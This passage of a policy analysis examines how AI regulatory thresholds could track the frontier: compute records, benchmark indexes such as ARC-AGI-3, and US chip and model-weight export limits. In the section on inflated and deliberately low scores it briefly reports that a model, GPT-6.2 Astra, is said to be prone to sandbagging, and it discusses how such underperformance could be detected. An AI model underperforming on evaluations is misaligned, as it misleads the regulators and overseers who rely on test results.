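If a law had applied the factor-of-ten rule to every model on the market and updated the threshold immediately, the threshold would have risen from 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP on 16 February to 4.6 × 10^25 the next day. The law's duties would have stopped applying to GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B (both 3.8 × 10^25), and about a dozen other models. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have remained above the threshold by 8 percent, much less than the likely error in the estimate.

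These models were as risky as they had been the day before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later, would also have been exempt and would never have triggered any duties if Epoch AI's central estimate of its training compute, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is right.

### Planning around a rival's run

Erben and colleagues object that a dynamic threshold makes planning uncertain for developers, since a competitor's run can move it. This is true, but the threshold only moves up. A company that plans to stay below it cannot find itself above it because of what a rival does. The unpleasant surprise is a smaller one, which is to have paid for testing and security staff for a model that then turns out to be exempt. (The threshold could fall if the regulator corrected an inflated record, or if the law counted only recent runs.)

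Most of the remaining uncertainty would disappear if each training run were subject to the threshold in force when the company committed its computing resources. Kumar and Manning's three-month periods come close to this, though a run of two to six months can span two of them.

A longer lag would also help companies that are still planning their data centres, but the threshold would trail further behind the frontier. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at one-tenth of the record falls to about one-fifteenth of the current record with a three-month lag, and to one-fiftieth with a one-year lag. On Kumar and Manning's assumptions, this raises the number of models above the threshold each year from about 15 to 17 with the three-month lag, or 25 with the one-year lag. Covering the extra models seems a reasonable trade-off for giving companies a year's notice.

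The regulator could also publish a projection of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold, so a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP should reach 2 to 3 × 10^26 a year later. But the record rises in irregular jumps. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had held it since 2023 when Grok 3 raised it ninefold in a day. A projection would have been fairly close to the size of that increase but could not have given its date. Erben and colleagues mention a more robust variant that ties the threshold to the overall growth trend of frontier models instead of to one run.

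Capping how much the threshold can change each year would make the jumps smaller. If it could rise at most fivefold a year, or about 1.5-fold a quarter, it would have taken well over a year to fully reflect Grok 3. But the threshold would fall permanently behind if the largest runs kept growing faster than the cap allows.

### Announcing or hiding a record

The study's second objection is that leading laboratories could disclose their training runs strategically. A company that announces a record run raises the threshold, which may exempt its own smaller models. If it hides the run instead, its competitors' models stay covered, and it avoids the duties that apply to the hidden model until someone finds out.

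A company that wanted to raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP by training a larger model would need a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $700 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. Falsely reporting a run that large would cost almost nothing, so the regulator should count only runs that it has verified. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, since companies under a fixed threshold are tempted to under-report. If the threshold is tied to the largest run, the regulator also needs to investigate any reported record run whose model performs unusually badly for its declared compute.

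Legislators could also reduce any one company's influence by tying the threshold to the second-largest run or the median of the top five. The table applies several of these versions to all models on the market at the time of Grok 3.

| Version of the rule | Threshold on 18 February 2025 (FLOP) | Does it still cover GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the record, updated at once | 4.6 × 10^25 | No |
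| One-tenth of the record, updated each quarter | 5.0 × 10^24 | Yes, until 1 April |
| One-tenth of the record, rising at most 1.5-fold a quarter | 7.5 × 10^24 | Yes, for over a year |
| One-tenth of the second-largest run | 5.0 × 10^24 | Yes, until other large runs follow |

Tying the threshold to the second-largest run protects best against a single exaggerated or unusual figure. It does little against concealment, because every company that hides a large run still lowers the threshold or keeps it from rising.

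### Efficient models below the threshold

Erben and colleagues think the most serious problem with a dynamic threshold is that it may miss gains in algorithmic efficiency. Adding a lag, a projection or a cap to the formula does not solve this, because the formula still contains no information about what models can do.

The figures for 2026 support them, because the rule would have exempted some of the year's most capable models. If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is just under 10^26, and Anthropic says that many of its models used considerably less than that. A commenter on backslashN's post quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that the models at or below 10^26 include some that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities", though the commenter thinks that Anthropic's largest models probably used more.

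The regulator therefore needs a second way to bring a model into scope, based on evidence other than compute. One candidate is pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before developers refine it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures after OpenAI had released its own. An unusually low loss from a small run would be a reason to examine the model more closely. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when developers train it to solve problems and write code.

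### Why the rule suits reporting better than a ban

Even if every company reports honestly, the rule keeps the number of regulated models roughly steady by letting unregulated models become more capable. With the largest run growing fivefold a year, the threshold reaches the size of today's largest run in about 17 months. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, the effective compute available below the threshold grows fifteenfold a year, and an exempt model can match today's largest in about ten months.

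Kumar and Manning point out that whether this is acceptable depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Exempting models of a familiar size from a reporting duty does little harm, because reporting mostly serves to tell the government what is new. Exempting them from a duty to protect models from theft is harder to justify, because the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous after a rival trains a bigger one.

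This formula does not work for a ban. Suppose a treaty prohibits any training run above one-tenth of the largest to date. If every state complies, nobody sets a new record, so the threshold never changes and is in effect a fixed number. If one state cheats with a run ten times the old record, the threshold rises tenfold, and every other state may lawfully train a model as large as the old record. To prevent this, the treaty would have to exclude illegal runs from the formula, but the threshold would then stay fixed until someone decided to change it.

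## Thresholds tied to benchmark scores

A threshold tied to benchmark scores measures performance directly, so it would cover models that reach frontier ability with little compute, which a threshold tied to the largest training run exempts. The EU AI Act already allows for a benchmark threshold. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. *Recital 111* defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act names no tests or passing score, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that it leaves those choices to technical experts.

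### From test results to a legal category

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how the experts could decide. The European Commission (2025) published their study alongside the one by Erben and colleagues, as outside advice that does not bind it. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a varied basket of benchmarks. The study suggests MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and parts of two benchmarks on which a model works as a software or machine-learning engineer.
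2. Test many models of varying ability on all of them, and rescale the results so that each benchmark has the same average and spread.
3. Find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The statistical technique for this is principal component analysis, and the study interprets the resulting number as general capability.
4. Pick a reference model on the border of what the law should cover. Its number becomes the threshold.
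5. Calculate the same number for each new model and compare it with the threshold.

As a demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models. Their formula takes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a weight, which is 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. The model's score is the sum of these four products minus 5.25.

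GPT-4o's results on the four benchmarks were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a score of 0.99 before rounding. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. Neither is in their table, but if the reference were o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two models would qualify. They leave the choice of reference to the enforcement authority, and it affects which models qualify far more than the statistical method does. The four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, and a plain average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version similar to this average for a regulator that wants an easily explained method.

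To reduce the burden on small developers, the study proposes testing in stages. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. Models that score 65 percent or higher go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent. Only the models that remain after that take the expensive engineering tests.

The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time, about 4 percent of all pairs of models swapped places. But small errors matter most for models that score close to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under GPT-4o, and would have matched it with 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or three or four more correct answers.

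The demonstration also contains errors, as the study acknowledges. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept reaching its text limit before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without such long reasoning, came fifth. In a real classification, DeepSeek-R1's low rank would have exempted a model that the law was meant to cover. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73 percent on MATH-level-5, well above GPT-4o's 48 percent, presumably because its score was missing and the study filled it in with a statistical estimate.

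Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, perhaps with the help of an expert group. Although the formula calculates a model's score, people choose the tests and the reference model, so the proposal is a form of revision by a decision-making body.

### One scale for models that took different tests

The study's method needs a result for every model on every benchmark, and each change of basket breaks the series. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids both problems by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses this equation:

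expected score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent when it is two units above.

Suppose model A scores 88 percent on benchmark X and 50 percent on benchmark Y. X is then two units easier than Y. Model B has no score on X but scores 73 percent on Y, so B is one unit more capable than A. If B also scores 50 percent on a new benchmark Z, then Z is one unit harder than Y, and B's results link Z to the older benchmarks. A computer does this for all models and benchmarks at once by finding the values that best fit the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible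 combinations. Unlike estimates of effective compute, the method uses no data on training compute.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while the paper's original scale puts GPT-4o at 1.77 and the strongest version of GPT-5 at 2.65. On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A legislature could use this figure to cover every model less than a year's progress behind the leader. Such a rule would cover nine of the paper's 17 example models, and GPT-4.5 would fall short by 0.01 units. A year's progress also keeps roughly the same meaning as scores rise, unlike a gap in percentage points.

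An official index would still depend on who chooses the benchmarks. According to the paper, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes periodic updates as new results come in. A model's index value can therefore change after a regulator has classified it, even if nobody tests it again. This is most likely for models whose position depends on new benchmarks, whose difficulty is probably overestimated, according to the paper.

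Companies' own figures cannot simply replace a public index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its results are not directly comparable with the public index.

A single number also hides differences that matter for risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI capabilities "jagged" because models excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their general score predicts, and worse on one that involves images. A model with an average index value could be unusually good at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens, so a regulator worried about that ability needs a separate test for it.

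The index may help detect unexpected acceleration in AI progress. In the paper's simulations, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions. But in simulations without acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. The index is reliable enough to prompt an expert body to investigate, but a formula that tightened the threshold at every alarm would often be reacting to noise.

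### How fast single benchmarks wear out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A score of 100 percent means completing every level with no more actions than a typical person needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, when the best frontier model scored 0.51 percent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores below half a percent for both models. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent on 9 July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 percent for that model on 24 July.

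GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent on the standard setup, which is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It reports 99.9 percent on an adapted setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The best official score had risen from 7.8 to 99.9 percent in eight weeks, well within the six months between reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

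Other benchmarks have become outdated almost as quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 about a year later. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* judged the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, to be well beyond the best models. The following September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4.

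Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. According to the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC-AGI-3 met this criterion on 17 November, less than eight months after its launch, but only if adapted setups count. The best score on the standard setup was 79 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The definition can also miss a test that no longer separates the top models. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, ten of the entries since June share a top score of exactly 98.5 percent, which is still 1.5 points below the nominal ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues foresee such cases, which can arise when some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and would let the regulator lower the ceiling.

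### The rule "within 10 points of the best score"

Suppose a law covers every model that scores within 10 percentage points of the best model on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 the leading candidates for best model were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the adapted one. Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), and ARC Prize's results list gives it 97.7 percent, evidently also on an adapted setup.

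| Scores that count | Threshold | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setup for all | 69 | Covered (70.3) | Covered (79) | Exempt (62.7) |
| Adapted setup for all | 90 | Covered (100) | Covered (97.7) | Covered (99.9) |
| Adapted for OpenAI, standard for Anthropic | 90 | Covered (100) | Exempt (79) | Covered (99.9) |

If the regulator uses the same type of score for both companies, the law covers both of the newest models. If it compares OpenAI's adapted score with Anthropic's standard score, Fable 5.2 is exempt even though it has the highest standard score. This could easily happen by accident, for example if one company's adapted result arrives before the other's. Even when the regulator treats the companies equally, whether the law covers GPT-6 Astra depends on which type of score it uses. Whoever chooses the test setup therefore decides which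 models the law covers, even if the 10-point figure stays the same.

The meaning of 10 points also changes as a benchmark ages. In May 2026 the rule would have covered every model, even one that scored zero, because none had reached 1 percent. On 24 July, based on official scores, it would have covered only Claude Opus 5. Forty days later, GPT-6 Astra's adapted score would have exempted Opus 5, even though Opus 5 was no less capable than before. On ARC-AGI-1, where scores have bunched near the top, the rule would cover 28 of the 37 entries since June.

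### Inflated scores and deliberately low ones

Companies compete for high scores because high scores attract customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.9 percent score to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and reported that the company revised five published figures after the launch. An earlier dispute was about GPT-5.6, which scored 7.8 percent on the official setup, where its reasoning was discarded after each action. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran the test with its own settings and claimed a better result than Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs a standard setup with no company-specific settings.

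Outsiders can raise scores too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program and test them against what happens. Existing Claude models reached 99 percent with this software when the best official score was 7.8 percent. Part of the difference arose because they used the public games, on which GPT-5.6 scored 13.3 percent without their software. They also raised the score by using a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 percent and keeping the higher result.

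The higher scores are not fraudulent, and they may be better for judging risk, because customers use models with tools and stored reasoning, and so would anyone who wanted to misuse them. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. To learn what a model can do, a regulator should test it with the best available setup, provided that every company's model gets an equally good one. The regulator should also fix how long the model may reason, since GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on that setting alone.

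Once a high score brings legal duties, some companies will prefer a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that a company can get one by making the model itself worse at the tests or by testing a capable model badly. They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. They also expect reputation to help deter deliberately low scores, because a low score makes a model look weak to customers.

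Concern for their reputation should discourage companies that compete for first place from lowering their scores. It would have less effect on a company just above the threshold, whose customers would hardly notice a loss of two points, and none on a model that a company uses only internally. A company could also advertise one score and submit another without lying, since the same model can have different honest scores. GPT-6 Astra has two that are 37 points apart. A simple remedy would be to let the regulator use the highest score that a company has published anywhere.

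The study would also let the authority's result replace the company's if the authority gets a much better one "with the same methods". That wording is too narrow, because if a company deliberately chose weak methods, the authority would get the same poor result by repeating them. The study prescribes the procedure for question-and-answer tests in enough detail to prevent this. It concedes that engineering tests leave more room for deliberately weak testing, and these tests become more important as the simpler ones become too easy.

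A model can also score low without the company causing it. Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is prone to sandbagging, or performing below its real ability.

### Secret tests, official testers and broad baskets

Companies cannot train on questions they never see, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 120 tasks fully private. It calls another 120 semi-private because it sends them to commercial models over the internet and some may leak. The official scores of frontier models on ARC-AGI-3 also come from a semi-private set. To keep questions fully secret from a company, a tester would have to run the company's model on the tester's own computers, and few companies would hand over a frontier model voluntarily. A law could require them to, or provide for tests at a secure site.

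Developers also cannot assess themselves with secret tests, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues want the main benchmarks to be public and treat hidden ones as an optional check. Using both is best. A model that does much better on the public questions than on hidden ones of equal difficulty has probably seen the answers, and one that does much worse on the public questions may be underperforming on purpose. Hidden questions are less useful against a model that deliberately underperforms on every test.

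Epoch AI finds that published scores for the same model differ because testers use different settings, which they often do not report. Official testers would remove these differences. Money is not a major obstacle. The standard test of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost ARC Prize about $26,000, which is far more than the $1,000 that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest as a guide for one benchmark, but a tiny part of the cost of training a frontier model. Time is a greater constraint. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning setting because it had too little time before the release, and its results list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for the later Opus 5.5. A law would therefore have to guarantee testers access some weeks before release.

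Using several benchmarks makes manipulation harder because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that is strong on nine tests and weak on the tenth therefore stands out. But the low score may reflect honest specialisation, as with the Claude models' low scores on image tests, so it should prompt an inquiry, not an automatic penalty. Testing in stages loses some of this protection, because one low score on MMLU-Pro ends the assessment. The authority could fix this by running the first test itself.

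### What a developer can know before training

Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training it, but they can only sometimes forecast its benchmark scores. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the statistical approach that Hobbhahn and colleagues build on can predict a new model's scores from its compute if the model belongs to a family that researchers have already analysed. Scores are therefore fairly predictable for a larger version of an existing model, but not for a new design. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that some researchers also argue that certain abilities emerge abruptly at a certain model size and surprise even the designers.

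The threshold may move while a developer is planning and building a model. Up to 18 months can pass between the first infrastructure plans and the finished model, so a regulator that revises the rules every six months could do so three times in that period. Each revision may change the reference model and the tests. Past trends are an imperfect guide to where the threshold will be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and that a straight-line forecast from September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year.

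This uncertainty mostly affects companies some way behind the leaders. A company trying to build the best model in the world can assume that the law will cover it. If the regulator fixed the tests, the setup and the required score for each model at the start of its training, the other companies would be unsure only about how well their models would perform. The regulator could classify models provisionally by training compute until the scores are in, much as the AI Act's presumption does now.

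A model's score can also rise after release. The Act's Recital 111 recognises that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Zeng and colleagues used Claude models that were already finished, and reached 99 percent through better software alone. A model released well below the threshold could exceed it months later because someone other than the developer found a better way to use it.

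## US export limits tied to what competitors can already make

If a Chinese company can buy an equally good chip at home, refusing to sell it an American one costs the seller money and protects little. An export limit can therefore follow what competitors already make, whereas a frontier-linked threshold follows the largest training run to date. A US congressman has proposed a competitor-based limit for chips. The Commerce Department wrote one for AI models in January 2025 but never enforced it.

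### The rolling technical threshold

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it let sales resume. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, then asked for a "floating technical benchmark" set slightly above current Chinese chips. The committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* says that chips like the H20 outperformed anything Chinese firms mass-produced. Whether such a rule would have blocked the H20 depends on how far above Chinese chips it set the limit.

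The House Select Committee on China (2025) published the full proposal, a letter of 25 August from Moolenaar to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under this "rolling technical threshold", US companies could sell China chips that are at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China can make itself "at a commercially relevant scale". As a formula:

limit = value for China's best mass-produced chip × (1 + margin)

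The limit would apply to four parameters that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, already uses:

- total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- performance density, or TPP relative to the chip's area
- interconnect speed, meaning how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips
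- memory bandwidth, meaning how fast it reads and writes its memory.

Each year, US intelligence agencies would assess, with at least medium confidence, what China can make and in what quantity, and BIS would then reset the limits.

Moolenaar objects to basing the limit on US chips, for example by selling China the fourth-best US chip or one with half the performance of the best. Such a limit rises whenever US chips improve, even if Chinese chips do not. His proposed limit would rise only when Chinese chips improve, so that US companies could always offer something slightly better and keep Chinese customers dependent on their hardware.

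The proposal doesn't define the margin. It also doesn't specify whether a chip must stay within all four limits, which matters because a designer can trade one parameter against another. A chip with slow arithmetic and very fast memory could be worse than the Chinese reference on paper but better for some uses.

### The 10 percent cap in numbers

A limit on each chip does nothing about how many chips China buys. Moolenaar therefore adds a cap on China's total computing power for AI, at 10 percent of the US total, which counts both Chinese production and chips sold to China:

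chips that may be sold = (10% of US compute − Chinese compute) ÷ compute per chip sold

According to his letter, US companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025, and the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make up to 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in China that year. If all chips count equally, the cap is 1.4 million. Subtracting Huawei's 200,000 leaves 1.2 million that US companies could sell China.

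But the cap is on compute, and the chips are far from equal. According to a later letter from Moolenaar to Lutnick, published in December by the House Select Committee on China (2025), White House officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The number in each name is the number of chips, so Huawei used more than five times as many. If the systems are equal, a rough estimate is that one Huawei chip has 72 ÷ 384, or about 0.19, of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

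If every US chip is a Blackwell and the margin is 10 percent, each chip sold to China is worth 0.21 Blackwells, and the cap is 1.4 million Blackwells' worth of compute. Huawei's 200,000 chips use only 37,500 of that, which leaves room for 6.6 million of the weaker chips that the rule allows. The US fleet is a mixture, so the table also shows the result if its average chip is half as powerful as a Blackwell. The last column uses three million Huawei chips, because the same officials reportedly expected production to reach "a few million" in 2026.

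| How chips count | Chips US companies may sell if Huawei makes 200,000 | If Huawei makes 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.2 million | None |
| By performance, average US chip equal to a Blackwell | 6.6 million | 4.1 million |
| By performance, average US chip half a Blackwell | 3.2 million | 0.7 million |

These figures are crude. Moolenaar accepts that CloudMatrix outperforms NVL72 on a single-server benchmark, so a Huawei chip is probably worth more than 0.19 Blackwells, and the US total would also have grown by 2026. Still, the choice of unit alone changes the result in the middle column more than fivefold. In the last column, the cap either stops all sales or allows millions, depending on the unit. Performance is the right unit for a cap on compute, but it makes the cap much looser than the chip counts suggest.

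Officials would also have to decide whether to count one year's chips or everything a country owns. Moolenaar writes of the compute "that a nation possesses", which suggests counting everything. By his December figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a cap of 10 percent of the US total would be 7.5 percent of the world total. If China holds more than 30 percent of the rest, it is already over the cap and no further sales would be allowed.

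Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. The letter's definition of the cap covers chips that China makes and chips "sold into China", but it is unclear whether the second group includes chips that arrived illegally through intermediaries.

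### Was the 910C a Chinese chip?

The formula depends on the reference chip. In August, Moolenaar named Huawei's Ascend 910C as China's leading AI chip in both quality and quantity. By December, he was arguing that the available evidence indicated it was made in Taiwan and South Korea.

Moolenaar's main evidence came from TechInsights, a company that analyses semiconductors. It found that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea had made critical components of the 910C. TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company, in violation of US export controls. Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, or at all, without these companies' components. He also pointed to the 910D, which Huawei announced in July and which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was to produce. He described it as a step backward in capability.

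If he is right, the reference should be the 910D or something weaker, and the limit on US chips should be lower. The White House officials took nearly the opposite view. According to the press report that Moolenaar quotes, their estimates of Huawei's abilities and future output contributed to the decision to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20.

TechInsights' finding is the firmest evidence in the dispute because it concerns physical parts. But it shows where companies made existing chips, while the formula depends on what China can make now. In *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers have come close to the 5-nanometre class with older equipment, but that the resulting chips are larger, cost more and are more often defective. Whether that amounts to a "commercially relevant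 scale" is a matter of judgement. A state-subsidised chip industry can keep producing at a loss for years.

Nearly everyone who knows the subject also has a reason to bias their estimate of China's chipmaking ability. A US chip seller gains from a high estimate because it can then export better chips. US cloud companies and AI developers gain from a low one because, as Moolenaar argues, selling China even moderately better chips undermines them. His committee also has an interest in its own low estimate, since it wants tighter controls.

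Exaggerating how good its best chip is would let China buy better American ones, but it would also expose Huawei to stronger competition at home. Moolenaar writes that Huawei has been quick to present the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia, but in the headline of the Reuters story he cites, Huawei's chief executive accuses the United States of exaggerating the company's achievements. Beijing also may not want the chips on offer. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cites White House adviser David Sacks's statement that China was rejecting the H200.

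The two parts of the proposal offer some protection against exaggerated claims about Chinese production. Persuading the agencies that Huawei makes three million 910Cs would establish the chip as the reference and so raise the limit on quality, but it would also use up part of the cap and so lower the number of chips that US companies may sell. Exaggerating performance is more effective when production is small, because it raises the limit for every chip sold and adds little to China's counted total.

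The rolling threshold is only partly automatic. Multiplying four numbers by a margin takes no judgement, but the intelligence agencies have to choose the reference chip and decide what counts as scale, and BIS has to choose the margin. Government bodies therefore revise the threshold each year, using a formula only for the last step. A legislature could reasonably want this arrangement, but it should ask how companies can challenge an assessment that is likely to be secret, and what happens in a year when the agencies have only low confidence in their findings.

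A yearly reset gives chip companies little notice. A designer would have to guess the limit that will apply when its product is ready, and that limit depends on what a rival's factories can make. The limits could also take up to a year to reflect a Chinese manufacturing breakthrough, a delay that would mainly hurt US companies' sales. They would not change at all even if a new training method made every chip ten times as useful for AI.

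### Model weights and the strongest open model

BIS had already written a threshold that adjusted automatically to what competitors could make. BIS (2025) issued the AI Diffusion Framework in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework mostly restricted chip exports, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS would normally refuse a licence for companies based outside the United States and 18 listed partners.

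Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control started at 10^26 training operations, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* puts at roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt, in line with what BIS called its general practice.

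The rule also let these open models move the threshold for closed ones. A note on licence reviews explains that BIS did not control any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. It measured the match by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed to match the best open model

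The exemption makes some sense, because keeping a closed model from a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can download an equally capable one. It also would not have required anyone to collect secret data or make a decision, since everyone can see and test a published model. A company unsure whether its model was exempt could ask BIS to confirm it.

Suppose a developer publishes a model as good as the best that 5 × 10^26 operations would normally produce. The threshold rises fivefold that day, and every closed model below it can be exported without a licence. The rule compares the open model's capability with benchmarks but then converts the result into a number of operations, so a closed developer with superior methods could train a much stronger model on 4 × 10^26 operations and still export its weights freely.

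The compute "needed" could also mean two things. Suppose the same open model took only 5 × 10^25 operations because its developer had found very efficient methods. If "needed" means the compute required with those methods, the threshold stays at 10^26, however capable the model is. If it means the compute required with ordinary methods, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. The second reading requires an estimate of effective compute, which involves all the difficulties that Anthropic met. The provisions on licence reviews and on classification requests do not name the benchmarks, and one refers to an aggregate of scores while the other refers to an average.

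Anyone could publish the open model that raises the threshold, including a Chinese company that wants looser US controls. Doing so would be expensive because the company would have to give away a frontier model, so this is less of a worry than a false report of a record training run. An open developer could spend less by training a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which would raise the threshold further than the model's real ability justified.

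By 2026, open models were strong enough that linking the threshold to them mattered. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* describes two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as the most powerful open-weight models yet and close to the best American ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the lag is similar overall and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the threshold would have been roughly 40 to 60 percent of the largest run's compute. If that run used about 10^27 FLOP, only closed models above about 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed a licence. A threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would have covered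 many more models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the framework, including the category for model weights, on 19 November 2026. The United States now has no such control on weights at any threshold.

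### The chip limits now in force

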